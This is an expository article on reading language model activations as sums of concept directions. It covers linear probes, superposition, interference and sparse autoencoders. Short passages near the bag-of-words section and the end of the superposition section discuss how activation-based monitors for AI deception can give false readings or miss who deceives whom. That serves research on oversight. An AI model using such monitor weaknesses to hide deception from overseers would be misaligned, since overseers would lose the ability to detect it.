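# The bag-of-concepts assumption in reading language model activations

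## What it means to treat a layer's state as a bag of concepts

A language model turns text into numbers, passes those numbers through a stack of layers, and turns the result into a prediction of the next word. Interpretability researchers study what the numbers in the middle represent, and often read them as a list of concepts, such as "this passage is in French", "it mentions a bridge" and "it is a question". The bag-of-concepts assumption is the view that such a list fully describes what the model represents at that point. The list records how strong each concept is but not any order or grouping, and each concept can be present or absent independently of the others. Much of the field's everyday practice relies on this assumption, though few researchers would defend it explicitly.

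The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps one long vector, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it predicts the next token from those scores. An activation, or state, is this vector at one layer and one position. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 (2023), the vector has 4,096 entries, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them.

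### The formula

Write h for the activation. The assumption starts from a sum:

h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a concept direction, a vector of length 1 that stands for one concept, and each a is that concept's weight. Most weights are zero at any given moment. The b is a baseline that all activations share, and it is needed because activations do not centre on zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes each activation as a component common to all words plus a component specific to the word. Researchers usually estimate b by averaging many activations, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that subtracting this average made concept vectors much more relevant to their target. The average also contains the typical weight of every concept, so a reading taken after the subtraction measures a concept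 relative to its usual level, not zero.

We can read a concept's weight by subtracting b from h and taking the dot product with the concept's direction (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products): aᵢ = vᵢ · (h − b). In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) write this with an approximately-equals sign because it depends on most weights being zero and the directions being nearly perpendicular. The reading is exact when the directions are exactly perpendicular.

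In a toy example, a model's state has three numbers and represents three concepts. French has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), past tense (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and question (0, 0, 1), and the baseline is (1, 1, 1). A French question in the present tense might have weight 5 for French, 0 for past tense and 2 for question. The state is then (1, 1, 1) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 5, 3). Subtracting the baseline leaves (3, 4, 2). The dot product of this vector with the French direction is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, with past tense it is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, and with question it is 2. No single entry of the state corresponds to French, but the dot products recover every weight exactly because the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* notes that in real models, vectors for seemingly independent concepts are not in general perpendicular. One reason is superposition,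 the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions.

What a weight measures also depends on the concept. For a property that comes in degrees, a larger weight can mean more of it. An entity such as Paris does not come in degrees, and neither does a property that a thing either has or lacks. For these, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the size of the weight as the strength of the evidence for the concept, or as its salience for predicting the next token.

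### Finding the directions

The easiest method is the difference of means. Collect activations from texts with the concept and from texts without it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) takes both averages at one layer, at the last token before the model's answer. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives a recipe that uses 25 pairs of sentences, each pair identical except for the word that carries the concept. The formula shows why the pairs are matched. If activations are sums, b cancels in the subtraction, leaving the wanted direction times the gap in its average weight, plus every other direction times its own gap. Suppose the French texts in the toy example have an average French weight of 5, against 0 for the others, but also contain more questions, with an average question weight of 2 against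 1. The subtraction then returns five parts French to one part question, and the mixture can't be detected from the resulting vector alone.

A linear probe also starts from labelled activations. Training adjusts a vector w and a constant c until w · h + c predicts the label. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, fit their probe by ridge regression, which minimises the squared distance to labels of +1 and −1 while penalising large entries in w, and they score it on word pairs not used in the fitting. Training exploits anything in the activations that helps predict the label. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of label. Lee, Canby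 and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount a 2023 experiment on a small model of the board game Othello, in which probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a researcher to name the concept in advance. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder computes an activity for each of a very large number of latents, typically by taking a dot product with the state, adding an offset and clipping negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the state by summing the latents' directions, each multiplied by its activity. Training pushes the network to rebuild the state accurately with few latents active at a time. Someone still has to read the texts on which a latent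 is active and decide what to call it. Of the three methods, the SAE is closest to the formula, because it can only represent a state as a baseline plus a weighted sum of a few directions.

### Five claims

The assumption bundles together several claims that can fail separately.

| Claim | What it asserts | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | The state is b plus the weighted directions, with no extra term for combinations | Difference of means, SAEs |
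| One direction each | A concept has the same single direction in every context; only its weight changes | Difference of means, SAEs |
| Separate readability | A dot product with one fixed vector recovers a concept's weight, whatever the other weights are | Linear probes, SAE encoders, any score computed from a difference of means |
| Independence | Concepts vary across texts, and act on later layers, without regard to one another | Difference of means and probes, if the vector is to stand for one concept alone; SAEs, if latents are to match the model's own concepts |
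| No binding | Nothing in the state records which concepts belong together or who does what to whom | No method needs it in order to run; all three need it if their output is to count as a complete description |

Additivity and separate readability are different claims, though researchers have often treated them as one. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector that adds a concept to the sum from the vector that reads it out, using the concepts "cat" and "happy" as an example. To put numbers on their example, suppose cat is added along (1, 0) and happy along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A state with weight 2 for cat, weight 5 for happy and no baseline is (5, 4). Its dot product with cat's own direction is 5, far from the true weight of 2. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 2, because that vector is perpendicular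 to happy's direction. So the correct direction for adding a concept can be the wrong one for detecting it. With more concepts than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can cancel all the other concepts exactly.

Independence covers both how concepts occur in text and how they act inside the model. Independence in text matters for SAEs. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an idealised case in which each weight switches on at random, rarely and independently of the rest, and a capable SAE will recover the underlying directions. Actual text doesn't meet these conditions. Steering, which adds a direction to the state while the model runs in order to change its output, depends on independence inside the model. It is predictable only if the addition has roughly the same effect whatever else is in the state.

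### The linear representation hypothesis is a different claim

The linear representation hypothesis, the better-known idea in this area, holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised the term. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

There is no agreed version of the bag-of-concepts assumption. The strong form says that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and it already has counterexamples. The weak form says that some are, which is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. They also want researchers to say whether the claim concerns formation or use. Formation means that a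 linear function of the state predicts the concept to within a stated error, and a successful probe is evidence only of this. Use means that changing the representation changes the output accordingly.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had conflated two ideas. The first is that concepts are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger concept is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considered the second idea much deeper, and left open whether to also require that concepts can be read out almost linearly.

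These versions combine additivity, one direction per concept and separate readability to different degrees. None of them includes the claim that concepts occur independently, or that the state contains no information about how they relate. In the toy model, for example, every French text might also be a question, always with weights 5 and 2. Each state would still be an exact sum and each dot product would still return the exact weight, but anyone who knew one weight would know the other. The weights can vary together in this way because the formula restricts only how they combine into a state.

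### Concepts that can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch's paper is the most careful attempt to state the linear representation hypothesis, and it comes closest to including independence. Victor Veitch recalled in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that he soon stopped trying to decide whether the hypothesis was true and began asking what it meant. The literature offered at least three answers. In the subspace version, pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ along a common line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

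Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. For instance, switching a word from male to female turns "king" into "queen" without changing the language. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. English⇒French and male⇒female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A word can't be switched to both French and Russian at once, so English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable.

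They study the model's final step, where the probability of a next word y after a context x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), with λ(x) the vector for the context and γ(y) the vector for the word. They prove that if γ("queen") − γ("king") and all similar differences point in the same direction, then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are a linear function of the context vector, with coefficients given by that direction. This connects the subspace version to measurement. The subspace version also connects to intervention, because a matching direction exists for contexts, and adding it to the context vector raises the odds of the target concept without changing the odds of any causally separable concept.

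Training does not determine which directions are perpendicular, because one can stretch or shear all the word vectors, apply the compensating map to the context vectors, and leave every prediction unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors, assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French gives almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

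"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether LLaMA-2 represents concepts as directions, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, country⇒capital and four pairs of languages. For every concept except thing⇒part, held-out word pairs lined up with the concept's direction far better than random pairs did. The French⇒Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male⇒female direction did not. Adding the male⇒female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word.

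None of this makes concepts independent in the sense the bag needs. Causal separability concerns which combinations are possible. According to a footnote in the paper, separable concepts may well correlate in natural text, unlike in a random draw from the dictionary. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are each meaningful directions, though their values constrain each other. Most pairs of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular, but the verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises every noun.

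Later work has also narrowed what the results can support. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs hold only for the last layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has explained why. They add that random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, so the right angles are weaker evidence.

### The duck on the capybara

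The word "bag" comes from the bag-of-words model in text processing, which represents a document by how often each word occurs and ignores word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore get the same representation. The model is often good enough for sorting documents by topic.

Wattenberg and Viégas applied the comparison to neural activations in 2024, when they asked whether networks have structure beyond a "bag of features". In their example, the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector represents a scene that contains both animals. But a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck get the same vector, because addition gives the same result in either order. Including a direction for "perched on" does not distinguish the two scenes, because both contain that relation.

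Despite this argument, a state could be a sum and still distinguish the scenes if "duck on top" and "duck underneath" had different directions. Several binding schemes use this idea. A transformer also has a separate vector for each token position, so the relation might be encoded in how two of those vectors match. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing such relations, and researchers have been proposing ways around this limit ever since. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given language model uses any of them.

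Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "bag of concepts" when discussing a limitation of their Jacobian lens, which presents a state as a ranked list of words. Under the heading "Beyond a bag of concepts", they acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the three fit together. Dawlah and colleagues use the phrase in their title, and use it more precisely to mean an unordered set of concepts with no roles. The set {model, user, plan, deceive} could describe a model that plans to deceive its user or a user who plans to deceive the model, and someone monitoring an AI system for deception would want to know which.

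### Why the assumption is attractive

Reading a concept from a layer's state takes little compute. In LLaMA-2, where the state has 4,096 dimensions, scoring one concept takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with roughly 7 billion to run the model on a single token. The *Retrieval is Enough* recipe is short enough to give to an AI agent as instructions. The agent writes the 25 pairs, subtracts the averages and scores the target.

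The assumption also makes it seem possible to catalogue a model's concepts. If concepts combine freely, a dictionary of 10,000 entries covers every mixture of them, but if each ordered pair needed its own entry, the dictionary would need about 100 million. Even without pairs, the number of entries is large. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million latents by mid-2024, and Olah observed that it had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for the small coffee shops that the model could discuss. He guessed that the full number of concepts was at least a hundred times higher.

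Editing a state is as simple as reading it, since adding a direction introduces a concept and subtracting it removes the concept. In the toy example, subtracting 5 times the French direction from (4, 5, 3) leaves (1, 1, 3), which still registers as a question but no longer as French. In the best-known real case, from 2024, Anthropic researchers increased the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's output shifted to the bridge.

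Experimental results have not always fit the arithmetic neatly. Wattenberg and Viégas collected several reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modelled the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and its own ways of varying, instead of using single global directions. Their method often steered the models better than sparse autoencoders did.

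## Small networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions

The French-question example needed only three perpendicular directions in three dimensions. A LLaMA-2 state has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, but a language model can discuss far more than 4,096 things. According to the superposition hypothesis, models exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that each active concept produces small false readings for others. The hypothesis is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested it with small networks whose concepts they could specify in full.

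### The toy models

The input to each network is a list x of numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a state h = Wx with fewer dimensions. Column i of W is the direction of concept i, so h is the weighted sum from the bag formula without a baseline. The network then rebuilds the list:

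x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + c)

Here Wᵀh contains the dot product of the state with each direction, c is an adjustable offset for each concept, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and c to reduce the squared error, which can weight some concepts more heavily than others. The basic experiments build in additivity, one direction per concept and independence, but they leave open how many concepts the network can store and still read separately.

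With five concepts and two dimensions, the number of concepts a network stored depended on sparsity. When all the concepts were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

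The smallest case, two concepts in one dimension, shows why. The single number can store one concept exactly, or it can store the difference between the two. Storing the difference recovers both values exactly when only one concept is active, because the ReLU clips the other's negative reading to zero. When both are active, they partly cancel. Suppose the concepts matter equally and each is active with probability p. Storing one concept and guessing the average value of the other gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing the difference, with no offset, gives p²/3. At p = 1 the errors are 0.08 and 0.33, so storing one concept is better, but at p = 0.1 they are 0.031 and 0.003, so storing the difference is much better. The errors are equal near p = 0.57, where the best arrangement jumps from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in both their formulas and their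 trained networks, and compared them to phase changes in physics.

The pentagon needs the offset too. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones have a cosine of −0.81. If one concept is active with weight 1, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, but the readings for the two neighbouring concepts are still 0.31. An offset of −0.31 brings them to zero. It also lowers the active concept's reading to 0.69, and training lengthens the vectors to compensate.

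In a larger experiment with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each concept had to itself. They divided the squared length of a concept's vector by the sum of all the concepts' squared projections onto that vector's direction. A concept in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. As sparsity rose, the values clustered at particular fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. Several of these shapes solve an old problem about how to space mutually repelling points on a sphere. The researchers suspected that this neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model, but they were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

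### Replications and corrections

Outside researchers reproduced the basic results before publication. A team at Redwood Research found that the boundaries between arrangements moved considerably when the team replaced the ReLU with other functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two concepts in one dimension, without the offsets, and found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed, in which both concepts get the same direction and the network can't separate them. This can happen when both concepts are important and often active.

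Networks that haven't finished training can appear to use superposition. In a more recent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained networks with 20 concepts and 20 dimensions, where superposition has no benefit. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the concepts appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. A rare concept appears in few training examples, so its direction takes longer to settle.

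Bal also describes a new "diffuse sharing" arrangement, in which 160 concepts occupy 20 dimensions and each overlaps slightly with very many others. The evidence that this is a separate category is weak. Bal's printed formula for the fraction of a dimension omits a normalisation that the 2022 definition includes. With dense inputs, Bal classes all 160 concepts as having their own dimension, which is impossible in a 20-dimensional space. Under the 2022 definition, 160 evenly packed concepts would each get 20/160 = 0.125 of a dimension, which is above Bal's cutoff of 0.1 and would therefore count as ordinary superposition.

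In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measure superposition indirectly in networks whose concepts are unknown. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each latent's share of the total activity, and compute the effective number of latents (the exponential of the shares' entropy). Ten equally active latents count as ten, and nearly silent ones add little. Dividing the effective number by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known degree of superposition. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective latents than neurons, probably because their inputs are not sparse, which fits the 2022 account. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the measure peaked in early layers and then declined. These results depend on the quality of the autoencoder's dictionary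 of latents.

Bereska and colleagues also tested a suggestion from the 2022 paper that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If so, training networks to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. But for simple tasks and large networks, this training increased the number of effective latents while making the networks more robust.

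Interference has become a problem for studying a model's parameters as well as its activations. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call it a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining it in general.

### Interference by hand

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate three concepts in a plane. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). The directions are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only red is active, with weight 1, the reading for red is 1 and the readings for green and blue are −0.5, which a ReLU clips to zero. If red and green are both active with weight 1, the state is (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. Clipping still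 correctly identifies red and green as the active concepts, but gives them half their correct weights. If all three are active with weight 1, the state is (0, 0) and every reading is zero.

All the interference in that example is negative, but positive interference can put an absent concept on the list. Suppose two active concepts have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each with weight 1, and an absent third concept has direction (0.3, 0.3, 0.91), so its cosine with each active concept is 0.3. The state is (1, 1, 0), and the reading for the absent concept is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. An offset of −0.3 would cancel the interference from either active concept alone, but it leaves 0.3 when both are present.

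If concepts have random directions in d dimensions and k of them are active with weight 1, the typical reading for an absent concept is about √(k/d). To derive this, we can rotate the axes so that the absent concept's direction lies along the first axis. Its dot product with an active concept's direction is then the first entry of that direction. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, and in a random direction no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The absent concept's reading is the sum of k such overlaps. Because their signs are random, their average squares add up to k/d, whose square root is the typical reading. For k = 100 and d = 4,096, that is 10/64, or about 0.16.

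A false reading of 0.16 is small next to a true reading of 1, but with many absent concepts, some false readings can be large enough to pass for real ones. If a dictionary has a million directions and the noise follows a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.5 lets through about 690 absent concepts along with the 100 that are present. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 reduces the 690 to about four but also excludes about three of the 100.

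Directions in trained models are not random, so √(k/d) can be far off for a given concept. Training gives related concepts overlapping directions, as it did for the verb forms and language pairs in LLaMA-2. If the overlaps mostly have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling. A hundred overlaps of 1/64 with the same sign add up to 1.56, which is more than the reading of 1 from a concept that is present with weight 1. The weights also differ in practice, and a concept with weight 10 and a cosine of 0.1 adds as much to the reading as the concept being read would at weight 1.

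Training can influence which concepts interfere, and with which sign, but it can't eliminate the overlap, however it spaces the directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Welch–Rankin bound, a classical result that n directions of length 1 in d dimensions must include a pair whose cosine is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) in absolute value. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions.

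### What it costs to read linearly

Garg and colleagues show that the number of dimensions a state needs to hold m concepts, with at most k active at once, depends on how the concepts are read. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, allows any algorithm. A standard one finds the list of concept weights with the smallest total size that would produce the state. It recovers the weights exactly with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. A linear reader must instead use one fixed vector per concept, which can differ from the vector that adds the concept to the state. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice for linear readings within a fixed error, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

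For a million concepts, with natural logarithms and the unknown constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Reading method | Dimensions, up to a constant | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 | 216 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,382 | 5,526 |

The constants are unknown, so only the growth from one column to the next is meaningful. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the requirement for a general algorithm and multiplies it by three to four for a linear reader.

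The k² factor comes from keeping each overlap small. With k concepts active, keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to guarantee a total error below ε. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The logarithmic factor appears because the bound must hold for every pair of concepts, including the pair with the largest overlap.

That argument gives one arrangement that works. Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement does much better. They use a table of how strongly each concept's reading vector responds to each concept's direction. Perfect reading would put 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. But the vectors have d entries, so the table has rank at most d (at most d of its rows are independent), and a theorem Noga Alon published in 2003 shows that a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have a sizeable entry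 somewhere off the diagonal. They apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the concepts, so each of these subsets contains an interfering pair. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that at least one concept's reading responds noticeably to at least 2k others. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input with exactly k of those concepts active pushes the error past ε.

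The bound holds even when the reading vectors differ from the concept directions, so choosing better reading vectors doesn't avoid it. Adding an offset and a ReLU doesn't help either, because neither changes which of two states gets the higher reading. A general algorithm can do better because it processes all the concepts together.

Under the upper bound, the number of concepts a state can store still grows exponentially with its dimensions if k is fixed, even with linear reading. But k may not stay fixed in practice. Elhage and colleagues noted that if each concept is active with a fixed probability, adding concepts also increases k, and their bound then allows the number of concepts to grow only in proportion to the dimensions.

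Garg and colleagues require the readings to be right for every possible combination of k concepts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that more concepts can be active at once if the readings only need to be right for most combinations. They study a dot product followed by an offset and a ReLU, and test only whether it identifies the right concepts. If concepts switch on independently, well-spaced directions allow on the order of d/log n active concepts out of n, with high probability. A guarantee for every combination covers only on the order of √d. In one example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 in absolute value. The method correctly identifies a particular set of six active concepts, but the guarantee for this arrangement only covers combinations of at most three.

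So most of the disadvantage of linear reading comes from unlucky combinations of concepts, which would be rare if concepts occurred independently. But concepts in real text don't occur independently, and a combination that would almost never come up by chance can be common because of the topics people write about.

### One state, several lists

Even a perfect algorithm needs a rule for choosing between lists of weights that give the same state. In the colour example, the three directions add up to zero, so increasing all three weights by the same amount leaves the state unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare a dark red (weights of 1/3, 0 and 0 for red, green and blue) with a salmon (1, 2/3 and 2/3), which both give the state (1/3, 0). Allowing at most two active colours selects dark red. But it also means that the network can't represent salmon or white, and the method returns dark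 red even if the input was salmon.

The same happens whenever there are more directions than dimensions. The directions can then be added together, with weights that are not all zero, to give the zero vector. Adding any multiple of those weights to a correct list gives another list with the same sum. Some of these lists include negative weights, but requiring positive weights does not always leave only one list, as in the salmon example.

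The alternatives can all look reasonable. Suppose that "bridge" has the direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" (0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" (0.6, 0.8), and that the state is (3, 4). Three methods could describe it as follows:

| Preference of the method | Bridge | San Francisco | Golden Gate Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest concepts | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No entry for the Golden Gate Bridge | 3 | 4 | 0 |
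| Smallest sum of squared weights | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Each row adds up to (3, 4) exactly, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction accuracy. Taking a separate dot product with each of the three directions gives 3, 4 and 5, and the directions scaled by those numbers add up to (6, 8), twice the actual state. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favour short lists and can only use the directions in its dictionary, so its output depends partly on the model and partly on those choices. To find out which list the model uses, a researcher has to look beyond the state, for example at how later layers respond to changes in it.

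### Explaining away

Comparing concepts with each other can remove some of the false readings. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the principle with a lawn that could be wet from rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn hasn't changed. Statisticians call this effect explaining away.

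In the example with the false reading of 0.6, the state was (1, 1, 0), and the two active concepts read 1 each. Subtracting their contributions leaves (0, 0, 0), so the third concept's reading falls to zero. If the state is instead 0.6 times the third direction, or roughly (0.18, 0.18, 0.54), the third concept's reading of 0.6 is correct. The other two concepts read only 0.18 each, which is too little to produce it.

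With only three concepts in three dimensions, a different reading vector would separate these two states. Vafaii and colleagues prove a more general limitation, assuming that concepts switch on and off independently and that the state contains some random noise. If a concept's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of the state's dot product with a single fixed vector gives, for every state, the correct probability that the concept is present. A standard sparse autoencoder's encoder mostly relies on one such dot product per latent.

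Their alternative has no encoder. It updates the latents repeatedly, and active latents suppress others that overlap with them. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, single latents from this method detected labelled concepts better than latents from published sparse autoencoders. The method matched those autoencoders after about 6 million tokens of training, compared with their 8 billion. It also learns its directions differently, so explaining away can't account for all of the improvement. Vafaii and colleagues report that repeated updating has had mixed results on language models. Better comparisons between directions don't help much if the directions are wrong. In controlled experiments by another group, which Vafaii and colleagues describe, replacing only the encoder while keeping the learned directions failed to close the gap in recovering the true concepts.

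Some false readings remain even with the correct directions. In a pentagon, suppose a concept is absent but both its neighbours are active with weight 1. The neighbours partly cancel each other, and the state is 0.62 times the absent concept's direction. The absent concept therefore reads 0.62, while the two present ones read 0.19 each. Explaining away gives the wrong answer here, because the absent concept alone can account for the whole state, and a method designed to return short lists will report only that concept. Correcting the error would require additional knowledge, such as the fact that this concept never occurs with a weight below 1.

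### What a nonzero dot product shows

A positive dot product is evidence for a concept to the extent that the reading would be unusual if the concept were absent. That depends on the other active concepts and on how many directions the researcher has checked. In the random-direction estimate for 100 active concepts, a reading of 0.6 is nearly four times the typical noise, which is strong evidence if the researcher chose the concept beforehand. The same reading is much weaker evidence if the researcher picked the concept out of a million because its reading was high. This second case applies to the Jacobian lens, which ranks a whole vocabulary of overlapping directions.

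A reading of zero doesn't prove that a concept is absent either, as the three cancelling colours showed. A latent can also match a concept's direction well without detecting the concept. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on a toy network with 22 well-represented concepts and matched each concept to the nearest latent, ignoring the sign. Even in a well-trained autoencoder, two of the matched latents never became active when their concept was present. Each of these concepts belonged to a pair with opposite directions, and the matched latent pointed towards the other member of the pair. The concept therefore gave the latent negative activity, which the autoencoder clips to zero. Steering with such a latent could still change the undetected concept, because steering can subtract a direction as well as add it.

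In 2022, Elhage and colleagues warned against judging whether a model is being manipulative by how closely its internal state resembles earlier examples of deception. Unrelated concepts can raise that similarity. Random text is a poor baseline for a monitor that relies on this similarity, because it seldom contains the concepts that cause the interference. Honest text about secrets, plans and persuasion is a better baseline, because it activates many of the same neighbouring concepts without involving deception.

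## Sparse dictionaries trained on concepts that occur together

Concepts switched on independently in the basic toy networks, but in text they often occur together. Every passage about a dog is also about an animal, and passages about December often mention Christmas. An SAE trained on such text can rebuild a model's states accurately and still have latents that don't match the model's concepts. Researchers have shown this by training SAEs on artificial states built from known concepts, which lets them compare each latent with the concept it should represent.

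### The training objective

Write z₁, z₂, … for the latents' activities, which can't be negative, and d₁, d₂, … for their directions. The rebuilt state is then ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared error on the left falls as the reconstruction becomes more accurate. The sparsity penalty on the right grows with total activity, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

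When several lists add up to the same state, the penalty favors the one with the lowest total activity. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, rebuilding (3, 4) from "bridge" and "San Francisco" takes a total activity of 7, while the single "Golden Gate Bridge" latent takes 5. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activities for each state and sets the rest to zero, and a BatchTopK SAE spreads one limit over a whole batch of states. With either a penalty or a limit, the objective doesn't reward a latent for matching a concept that the model uses. A latent that combines two concepts can greatly reduce total activity or free up places under the limit, but only if the concepts often occur together.

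### Absorption

Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1). If we ignore all other concepts, a text about a cat gives the state (1, 0) and a text about a dog gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent per concept needs two active latents, with a total activity of 2, to represent the dog state.

If the dog latent's direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of animal and dog, the latent can rebuild the dog state by itself, with an activity of 1.41. The animal latent then has to stay off for dogs, or the rebuilt state would contain too much "animal". The encoder can keep it off by taking the state's dot product with (1, −1), which is 1 for the cat state and 0 for the dog state. The new dictionary rebuilds both states perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty, but its "animal" latent is now active on every animal except dogs.

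Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They proved that, in a simple case like this one, any degree of merging rebuilds the states perfectly, while the penalty falls as merging increases. They also trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made one concept occur only alongside another, without changing how often it occurred. The SAE showed absorption for those two concepts and still learned the other two correctly.

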